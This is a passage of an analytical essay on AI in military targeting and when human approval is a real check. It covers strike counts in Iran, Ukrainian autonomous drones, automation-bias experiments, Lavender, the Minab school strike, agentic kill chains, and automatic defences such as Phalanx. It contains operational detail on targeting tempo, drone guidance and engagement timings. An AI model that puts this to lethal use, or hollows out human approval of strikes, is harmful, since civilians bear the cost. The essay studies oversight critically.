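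The 4,000 "dynamic" targets in Caine's total, which appeared only after aircraft had taken off, are a better test of live speed. They were just under a third of the total, or about 105 a day. Maven could plausibly have helped a great deal with these targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that it combined data from "eight or nine systems" on one screen, suggested which unit should attack and with what weapon, and produced new target lists within minutes of a damage report. Kahn and colleagues write that commanders received in minutes information that used to take hours or days.

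The Washington Post's sources went further, saying that Maven and Anthropic's Claude were turning "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. If this refers to the opening attack, it is hard to reconcile with Caine's years of preparation, but it could describe the replanning that followed.

Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compares the opening days of the Iran campaign with earlier campaigns. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm in war, had to rely on what the attacking militaries announced.

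| Campaign | Targets declared hit | Average per day | Who supplied the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, first six months, 2014–15 | just over 3,000 | about 16 | US military |
| Gaza, first 23 days, 2023 | 11,000 | 478 | Israeli military |
| Lebanon, first day of escalation, 2024 | 1,600 | 1,600, then 280 later that week | Israeli military |
| Yemen, 52 days, 2025 | more than 1,000 | just under 20 | US military |
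| Iran, 12 days, June 2025 | 900 | 75 | Israeli military |
| Iran, first four days, 2026 | about 4,000 | about 1,000 | Airwars' estimate from US and Israeli statements |
| Iran, 38 days, 2026 | more than 13,000 | about 340 | US military |

Airwars warns that targets, strikes and munitions are different measures, because one strike may release several bombs and several strikes may hit one target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). But Airwars understands the comparison to be about firepower, so it is not evidence that the military chose targets twice as fast.

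AI seems to have removed one limit on long campaigns, the supply of targets. The Israeli magazine +972, which Airwars cites, reported that the Israeli air force used to run out of targets worth hitting when it struck 100 to 200 a day. An AI system called Habsora then let it find new ones much faster. But the software alone does not produce a high tempo. CENTCOM was already using elements of Maven by 2024, C4ISRNET reported, and in Yemen a year later it hit fewer than 20 targets a day. The size of the force and of the enemy evidently mattered a great deal.

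### Whether targets struck measure success

Counting targets measures effort rather than progress. The ChinaTalk podcast episode *Iran* likened CENTCOM's tally to the body counts of the Vietnam War, when American commanders reported enemy deaths as if they showed progress. Such a tally can count a mistaken strike, like the one on a girls' school in Minab, the same as a strike on a missile store.

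Iran's missiles are a harder test, because destroying them was a stated aim of the war. On 8 April Hegseth declared the missile programme "functionally destroyed" and said Iran could no longer build missiles. In June President Trump said Iran had 21% or 22% of its missiles left, up from the 18% he gave in May, according to AFP's *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left*.

By November, US intelligence estimated that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles and could build about 50 ballistic missiles a month. Even the lower figure is more than half the estimated pre-war stock, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. New production is unlikely to explain most of the remaining stock, since at 50 a month Iran would have built only about 350 missiles between the April ceasefire and mid-November. Either many missiles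 survived the bombing or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong. Officials described their assessment as low-confidence, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026).

Other results were mixed. Caine reported that US forces had sunk more than 90% of Iran's regular fleet, which is closer to a real measure of success because a sunk ship rarely returns to service. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* calls the air campaign tactically impressive but notes that the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, was closed as the war dragged on. The threat of Iranian strikes also pushed American carriers, stealth fighters and tankers farther from Iran, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The United States could choose and hit targets very quickly, but the Department of War Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) records that negotiations had stalled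 and hostilities continued at the end of June.

### Drones that steer themselves to the target

The gains reported in Ukraine are closer to a military result, because they concern whether drones hit their targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that, by early 2025, Ukrainian officers and manufacturers had told researchers that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. They also reported using one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

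These two figures support each other less than they appear to, because one nearly follows from the other. An army needs about eight drones on average for each hit at a success rate of 12%, and 1.3 at a rate of 75%.

The gain also depends on the pilot. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeeded 10% to 15% of the time, but 30% to 50% of the time with highly skilled pilots. A rise to 75% multiplies the success rate by about six for a pilot who starts at 12%, but by only 1.5 for one who starts at 50%. Soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, so the software's main benefit may be that ordinary soldiers can now do what used to take an expert.

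Success is loosely defined here, since operators expect the drone to hit within a "reasonable radius". It will probably hit a tank but may miss the weak spot where a strike would destroy it. The comparison would also overstate the software's benefit if the higher rate covered only drones that got close enough to lock on. CSIS found that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on the numbers. Their agreement is some evidence, but many of them use or sell the equipment, and a trial with similar pilots and targets would be much stronger evidence.

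The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing, called the technology "raw" and said the cameras on small drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. CSIS had reported an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat. Products differ, so these accounts could both be true, but the best figures may not apply to every drone. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones that year.

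The technology has since spread widely. Ukraine began putting AI guidance on short-range attack drones at scale in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). A defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, mostly with AI guidance (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The source gave no success rate, but Ukraine would have little reason to keep launching thousands of drones if their guidance usually failed. The sceptical verdict of 2025 therefore now looks out of date on how widely armies use the technology.

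People still chose the targets of the drones behind the 70–80% figure. Whatever its true size, the improvement came from better steering and did not require people to give up approving targets. The newer evidence is less clear. Janes describes the Hornet as able to detect and engage targets autonomously, but the source did not specify how often a person confirmed them. The Institute for the Study of War also mentions a Russian drone that reportedly selects its own targets and strikes without an operator's authorisation. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in tests, but there is no comparable figure for how often they hit the correct target.

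### Software that agents write

Researchers can measure speed better in software development, where they can randomly assign which tasks developers may use AI for. In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran such a trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

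That trial tested the AI tools of early 2025, so its productivity result is out of date. Its finding about self-assessment is more durable. Skilled people misjudged even whether the tools sped up or slowed down their work, which is a reason to treat the Ukrainian interviews with some caution.

METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. In February 2026 it estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both results were also consistent with no effect. The real gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and these may have been the tasks where AI helped most. Some developers were also running several agents at once, which makes time per task a poor measure of their output. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

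In the large projects of 2026, agents increased the amount of work done per person. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines in about two weeks for roughly $20,000, and the compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini did not approve each step. He spent most of his effort on the tests and environment that let the agents check whether their code worked, because they would otherwise solve the wrong problem.

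This method suits compilers because a new one can be compared with good existing ones. That January, the coding company Cursor had agents write a web browser of more than a million lines in about a week, but outside programmers who tried the published code could not at first get it to build. Agents have become much more capable since then, but the number of lines they write, like the number of targets struck, still measures output rather than success.

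Checking that output takes time. Developers in METR's first trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it wrote. In a later METR study, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests. That study used agents from 2024 and 2025, so the rejection rate may well be lower now.

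Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, found something close to the worked example in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more pull requests, but the time spent reviewing them rose by 91%. The comparison does not prove that AI caused either change, but we would expect this result if writing code became much faster while people still read it at the same speed. Of these figures, Anthropic's claim that automatic approval leads to about 25% more pull requests comes closest to measuring what dropping approval saves. However, Anthropic sells the product, and somebody may still have to review the extra code.

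### When speed decides the outcome

Speed is decisive when an opportunity closes before the slower side can act. CSIS gives the example of a drone chasing a fast vehicle. The video reaches the pilot two or three seconds late, so software may have to do the final steering for the drone to hit. Speed is also decisive against some dynamic targets in Iran and, more obviously, against an incoming missile. In the drone's case, though, the critical seconds come after a person has chosen the target, so the pilot's approval doesn't take up any of that time.

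In other cases, faster decisions don't speed up the whole operation because something else limits its pace. A targeting cell that made 1,000 decisions an hour, half of them to strike, would get through all 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign in 26 hours. The campaign took 38 days, so the speed of decisions probably did not limit it for most of that time. Aircraft had to fly, refuel and rearm, and the stock of weapons was limited.

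Replacing those weapons takes far longer than choosing their targets, and saving 2 minutes on each approval would not speed up replacement. The munitions cost $22.3 billion, according to the inspector general's report, or two-thirds of the war's estimated cost up to 29 June. A CSIS analysis covered by The Jerusalem Post found that restoring American missile stocks to their pre-war level could take three to five years, and POGO's *The American Military's Center of Gravity* gives lead times of four to seven years. Much of the shortage is in interceptors, which the United States fired to defend itself and its partners, so faster targeting did not cause all of it.

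Dropping human approval may become more valuable as each side adapts to the other's faster analysis, even if the benefit is small today. If Iranian or Russian crews learn to fire and move away within 3 minutes, more of their launchers will fall into the narrow window in which a machine can hit them only if it doesn't wait for a person's approval.

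## When human approval is a real check

Human approval works as a check only if the approver is more likely to refuse a wrong proposal than a right one. A person who approves everything the software proposes doesn't protect anyone.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. An officer who approves everything lets all 50 through. An officer who tosses a coin stops about 25 of them but also stops about 475 of the 950 correct ones, so 5% of the targets struck are still wrong. An officer who refuses 80% of the wrong targets and 10% of the correct ones lets through 10 wrong targets and 855 correct ones, which lowers the share of wrong targets to about 1.2%.

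### Four conditions

To tell wrong proposals from right ones and act on the difference, an approver needs time, independent information, competence and the freedom to refuse.

For human approval to be a real check, the approver needs enough time to examine the proposal while the action can still be stopped. They also need at least one source of information that was not used to produce the recommendation and did not come from the software that made it. They must understand both the subject and how the software tends to fail. Finally, they must be free to refuse, which means that a refusal stops the action and that they don't expect to be punished for it.

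An approver who lacks one of these cannot make up for it with more of the others. An expert who has an hour to decide but is using a wrong map will approve a strike on the wrong building. A junior officer who spots the mistake may still approve the strike if the last person to object lost their post.

Independent information is the easiest condition to overlook, because adding reviewers seems to add safety. If three reviewers each catch 80% of errors and judge independently, only 0.8% of errors get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the error is in a record that all three rely on, all three miss it, and so would a fourth reviewer who relied on the same record.

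Even when all four conditions hold, people stop paying attention. Anthropic's paid testers, for instance, refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than at the start.

### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

Reviewing 1,000 targets, roughly the number struck on the first day of the Iran campaign, would take 333 hours at 20 minutes per target. Finishing in a day would require 42 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, one person could finish in under six hours.

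If Maven really lets 20 people do the work of the 2,000-person cell of 2003, a headquarters could add the 42 reviewers and still need about 97% fewer people than that cell had. It could also start reviewing before the first day, since much of that day's list had existed for months or years. Spread over 30 days, 1,000 reviews would take about 11 hours of work a day, which two people could manage.

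Targets that appear suddenly are harder to review. There were about 105 a day in Iran, so spending 20 minutes on each would take 35 hours of work a day, which five people on eight-hour shifts could cover. But a truck that stops for ten minutes will be gone before a 20-minute review ends, however many reviewers are on duty.

A headquarters can also divide its review time unevenly. It might give 2 minutes to each of 900 targets in open country and 2 hours to each of 100 targets near homes. That takes 230 hours, compared with about 333 hours if every target gets 20 minutes, and it puts most of the review time where a mistake would kill the most people. But the method depends on accurate records of what stands near each target.

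Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers the time that operators get to review targets "exceedingly small", but he gives no figure. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes him as predicting that "mistakes will be made". When planners have known about a target for months, though, a short review is mostly the result of a staffing decision.

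### Experiments with aircraft

People show automation bias when they follow a machine's recommendation that they could have known was wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a recommendation that is right.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested both in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They also told participants that the adviser had either been tested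 extensively or was still being tested. Participants received no advice in some rounds.

As people learned more about AI, their automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results below cover only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants in the harder rounds could not always see enough to check the advice.

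| | Similar members of the public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice (automation bias) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right (algorithm aversion) | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of switching in rounds where the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate how common automation bias was because they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The last row is a better guide to what happens when software proposes a wrong target, but even that row seems to leave out people who had chosen the wrong answer themselves and kept it when the AI agreed.

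The figures for algorithm aversion probably overstate distrust. The number of rounds in the table is about what one would expect if it covered every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the participant had been right from the start. Such a person had no reason to switch. The study's conclusion that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias is therefore doubtful. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. (Real crews do sometimes disbelieve a correct machine, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988.)

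The cadets seemed better at judging when to trust advice. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they thought the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when they thought it was not. The public's rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets were also better at the task itself, getting 77% right in practice against the public's 52%, barely better than guessing.

The study cannot establish why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference, but their analysis gives this little support. Neither a participant's background in AI nor their practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice.

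The study has other limits. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and the participants were students who had not yet served as officers. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets' rate of automation bias is based on only 20 mistakes. The AI was also wrong far more often than a useful military system would be. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets might therefore have done worse if the AI had first given them 200 correct answers in a row.

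### Experts in a hurry

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied time pressure among professionals doing a task from their own field. The participants were 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working system that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

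The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because one type of genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI's help then made the same mistake as the AI. In 29 others, the AI helped an expert correct a mistake.

Harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates in each condition. With the countdown, they missed the true figure by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it, but 19 cases that vary this widely are too few to establish that the countdown made them worse.

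There is firmer evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI. A simple way to describe this is

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI's estimate,

where *w* is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who copies it. A closely related measure rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. An expert does not have to accept the AI's answer to be misled. If the expert's own estimate is 20%, the AI's is 40% and *w* is one half, the final estimate is 30%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold.

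More reliance on the AI wasn't harmful overall. With the AI's help, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points when there was no countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 harmful changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two estimates of the same image.

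In both experiments, people could catch the machine's mistakes because they could see the aircraft or the tissue on the screen, but an officer approving a target may have only a summary to go on.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published the best-known account of people approving an AI system's targets without enough time to check them. Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army began relying on it after checking several hundred cases and finding it right about 90% of the time. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

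If that is accurate, the review was nearly worthless. Checking that the target is a man catches only the errors in which Lavender marked a woman. It misses a male teacher marked because his name is similar to a fighter's. If 10% of the 37,000 were wrong, Lavender had marked 3,700 people by mistake. Reviewing everyone on the list takes 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. An army at war could have found the 52 people needed to do the longer review in a month, working eight hours a day.

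The Israeli army denied the account. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Even if that rule existed, officers could have skipped the examination. The 20 seconds may also have covered only one of several steps. Outsiders cannot tell without records of individual decisions.

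Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They attribute the results to how much certainty Israeli commanders demanded before an attack, relying on a later Washington Post investigation. They say this in a footnote without setting out the evidence, so it weakens the officers' account but does not refute it.

Their explanation would not make the approval any more effective. If commanders have decided that a 90% chance of being a fighter is enough, an officer who studies a case for an hour and arrives at 90% has no grounds to refuse it. The officer would then lack the freedom to refuse, not the time to decide. Better training against automation bias would not help, since the officer would be following a policy rather than the machine. Kahn and colleagues recognise this kind of failure when they warn that a military could direct staff, through its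 procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran campaign, the US hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, with two cruise missiles. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts go as high as 175.

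The mistake began years earlier, when a building that American intelligence had classified as an Iranian naval facility became a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times and The New York Times, describes how an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The database's automated replacement is years late. Staff later reviewed the building several times using imagery that was seven years old, but nobody corrected the entry.

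The school had probably been on a list of targets chosen well in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes several layers of human review for such targets. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison. Newer images showed added walls and a separate entrance, and a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But a reviewer looking only at the old record had little reason to check the newer images or the listings.

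This is the case of three reviewers relying on the same wrong record. Each could have worked carefully and honestly and still approved the strike. Checking a current map for five minutes would have helped more than studying the same file for another hour. Spending more time on targets near civilians would not have helped, because the database listed this one as a military building.

About seven people on duty at any moment could have given each of 1,000 targets 20 minutes of review over 48 hours, so time was not the main obstacle. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources told CNN that the targeting software contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, officials chose not to look for better information despite warnings that what they had might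 be out of date. The military also has an optional process, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Nobody has established publicly whether Central Command used it.

There were also signs of problems with competence. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven programme, said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Bloomberg, as relayed by EconoTimes, reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked this to staff cuts. No public account describes anyone trying to take the school off the list, so we cannot tell whether a refusal would have worked.

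### What part AI played in Minab

In March, Turse (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Report* that a US military "targeting error" had led to the Minab school strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) reports that the internal inquiry blamed human error rather than the technology. Albergotti's sources agreed, and thought AI would have been less likely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information.

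Later reports attributed a larger role to AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had used the outdated label and listed the school among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. This account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon still had not released its findings.

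These accounts are less contradictory than they seem. People left the wrong label in the database, and software may then have passed it on in a form that looked like a new judgment. An officer who sees a site in the database and again in Maven's recommendations may think two sources support the choice, when Maven has copied the database. The site in Minab had probably been on planners' list for a long time, so they might well have chosen it without Maven, in which case the copying made no difference.

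Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up this type of error. He wants militaries to ask for tools designed to prevent civilian harm. The Decoder mentions the idea of automatically comparing the target list with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This automated check would give the approver independent information, which the school needed more than it needed another human reviewer.

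### When an agent prepares the file

In Minab, people had built most of the record. AI agents may soon do more of this work, and Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that a person's later approval would then have little substance. She means agents built around a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. These agents can plan, use tools and remember their earlier actions.

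Suppose a commander says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. With older software, programmers had to set the goals and thresholds beforehand. An agent can work out what to look for itself. It chooses which cameras and drones to use, resolves conflicts in their data, and stops when it has enough evidence. It may also decide when to consult a person. Its stored records of earlier missions can change all of these choices.

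Davidovic argues that a person's judgment counts only if its content at least helps explain why the military struck one target and not another, so pressing the button last is not enough. In her view, the commander's intentions and the information about possible targets mostly explain that choice. An agent of this kind handles both, since it turns the intentions into smaller goals and selects and interprets the information. She concludes that the person who approves the result adds very little, and that using these agents to prepare lethal decisions is incompatible with the human judgment that governments say they require.

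She compares the approver to a prosecutor who receives evidence against a suspect from a police officer, but not the video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the suspect is wrongly charged because the officer left out the video.

She also answers three objections. People design and test the agent, but she thinks their judgment is too far from any particular strike to explain it. People could monitor the agent while it works, but there would be so much to follow that they would need another AI, and they would then be judging that AI's performance rather than the target. A person could make the final decision, but they would still be reasoning about information the agent selected.

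It isn't clear how soon this will matter. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, battle-management software from the arms company Anduril, and she finds no public evidence that it has a language model at its centre. But the Pentagon's Agent Network project aims to build agents for this kind of work, and the Pentagon has offered a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

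One objection is that if filtering alone made approval empty, most approvals were empty long before AI, because commanders have always depended on staff to decide what they see. Davidovic could answer that staff officers are people, so their judgment is still human judgment, and a commander can question them. That is a fair answer about the whole chain of decisions, but it doesn't show that the person giving approval is well informed. In Minab the filtering was largely human, and whoever approved the strike was no better informed as a result.

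The best reply is that checking an answer is usually much easier than finding it. An agent may search millions of records before it proposes a building as a target, but a person can check whether the building is a school without repeating that search. A recent image and a map are often enough, provided the agent did not choose them. If the person sees a playground and refuses to approve the strike, that judgment explains why there was no strike, which meets Davidovic's own standard. The prosecutor in her example could likewise have asked the suspect where he was that night.

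Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and doesn't call for one. She warns governments against relying on a final sign-off that is only "window-dressing", and recommends better testing and some controls that the language model cannot reinterpret. One such control would be a fixed rule that no strike proceeds until a person has checked a separate source. This would address her worry that the agent decides when to ask. Because the check takes time, the rule suits buildings that have been on a list for months better than trucks that stop for ten minutes.

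The reply is weaker when the approver has no separate source to check. A map can show that a building is a school, but the evidence that a particular man is a fighter may consist entirely of phone records and messages that the agent selected, translated and summarised. An approver who spent 20 minutes on that evidence instead of 20 seconds could still have no way to find a message that the agent left out.

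## Delegating protective decisions

Checking a map or a recent image takes minutes, and an incoming missile may leave a ship's crew only seconds. The case for letting a machine act without approval is therefore strongest for protective decisions, such as shooting down that missile. It rests on four premises:

- The threat arrives faster than a person can respond.
- The target is an object and not a person.
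- Acting by mistake does less harm than failing to act.
- The people who deploy the system have tested it for the situation it will meet.

If all four premises are true, waiting for approval leads to deaths and gains nothing. But the premises depend on one another. If a person can answer in time, the alternative to automatic action is to ask that person rather than do nothing. The harm from a mistake also depends on what the target might actually be.

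Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the harm if a real threat gets through, and *H* the harm from acting on a false alarm. If the action always stops a real threat, acting does less expected harm than doing nothing when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

When a false alarm wastes only ammunition, *H* is close to zero and almost any alarm justifies firing. When *H* and *L* are equal, firing is justified only if the alarm is more likely real than false.

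### Seconds available to a ship

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. According to the US Navy's *MK 15*, it can search for, assess, track and fire at a target by itself, then check whether the target has been destroyed. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* reports that in automatic mode one version ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and opens fire at about 3,600 metres.

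On 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down without injury or damage (CENTCOM, 2024). Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) cites an official who confirmed that the ship used Phalanx. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the interception about 1.6 kilometres from the ship and the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 km/h, or 306 metres a second. Dividing distance by speed gives the time left before impact. The last column is for a missile three times as fast, roughly the speed of the fastest supersonic cruise missiles.

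| Distance from the ship | What happens there | Seconds left at 1,100 km/h | Seconds left at 3,300 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,900 m (8 miles) | Closest of the earlier Red Sea interceptions | 42 | 14 |
| 9,100 m | Phalanx ranks threats | 30 | 10 |
| 3,600 m | Phalanx opens fire | 12 | 4 |
| 1,600 m | Gravely's interception | 5 | 2 |

A sailor watching the gun has 18 seconds between the ranking and the first shot to stop a mistake, or 6 seconds with the faster missile. Approving each shot would be much harder, because if six missiles arrived together, the sailor would have 3 seconds per missile, or 1 second if all six were the faster type.

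The argument that there is too little time for human approval therefore holds for the gun, but not for all of a ship's defences. CNN's sources, quoted in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, said that American destroyers had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more. If a ship detects a missile much farther out than that, its officers may have enough time to approve the first shot. The official who spoke to Navy Times would not explain why Gravely had needed its last line of defence.

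The other premises usually hold for Phalanx too. A cruise missile carries nobody, and a burst fired at nothing over an empty sea does little harm. In a 1975 test, a prototype on an abandoned destroyer shot down every missile that testers fired at the ship. Two years later, another gun picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy jamming. But a test covers only the conditions the testers thought of. In 1996, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. (Both crew members ejected and survived.)

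### A jet about to hit the ground

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force began installing in F-16 fighters in 2014 meets the premises even better. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

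Suppose a jet is diving straight down at 250 metres a second and pulls out at 5 g, or about 49 metres per second squared. Ignoring gravity and any change in speed, the radius of the turn is the speed squared divided by the acceleration, 250² / 49, or about 1,280 metres. The jet must therefore start to pull up about 5 seconds before it would hit the ground. A pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn cannot approve anything in that time.

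The system has no target, so it cannot mistake a person for an object. A false alarm causes an unwanted climb, which is dangerous mainly near other aircraft, and the pilot can override it. Engineers kept false alarms rare by making the software wait until almost the last moment to act, which leaves little room for map errors. The pilot also bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit, whereas a missile battery's mistakes can kill people other than its operators.

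### Interceptor drones and the problem of numbers

Terrill (2026), in *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors*, reports that Powerus's new Guardian 3 launches as soon as a threat is detected and uses AI to strike it. The report describes a product its manufacturer has just announced and is not evidence of how the interceptor performs in combat.

The premise that people have too little time to decide is weaker for drone defence than for Phalanx. The Shahed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukraine fly at roughly 185 km/h, or 51 metres a second. If radar detects one 10 kilometres away, the defenders have over three minutes, which is enough for a person to look at a camera picture. If 50 arrive together, one operator has less than 4 seconds for each drone, while ten operators dividing the work have 39 seconds for each. The shortage of time comes from the number of drones,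 so more staff can partly fix it.

An interceptor's target is usually an uncrewed drone, but light aircraft and helicopters can fly at similar speeds. A defender could launch the interceptor at once and have a person confirm the target through the interceptor's camera on the way. The interceptor can turn back, so only the strike needs approval. But jamming may cut the link before the person answers. The interceptor must then either abort, which lets the attacking drone through, or strike without confirmation.

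### Cutting off machines and accounts

Security software can disconnect a computer from a network or suspend a user's account when it detects an intruder. Microsoft sells this feature as automatic attack disruption. Suppose a malicious program spreads to 20 machines a minute. An analyst who takes 15 minutes to respond will face 300 infected machines, but software that acts in 15 seconds will face five. If the alarm is false, someone loses the use of a laptop until an administrator restores access.

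All four premises can hold for an ordinary office network where the software's owners have tested it. The automatic shutdowns that OpenAI wants after the Hugging Face break-in are also good candidates for delegation, because the company can restart a paused training run.

Automatically isolating a machine can do serious harm when it runs a hospital's drug records or a power station's controls. An attacker can also trigger the defence on purpose, for example by faking suspicious logins for every doctor in a hospital so that the software suspends all their accounts. A faulty rule can cause harm just as quickly. In July 2024, a defective update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That software was not cutting off suspected intruders, but the case shows how much damage protective software can do when it has deep access to many machines. A sensible safeguard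 is to let software isolate a few machines by itself and require approval beyond that number.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

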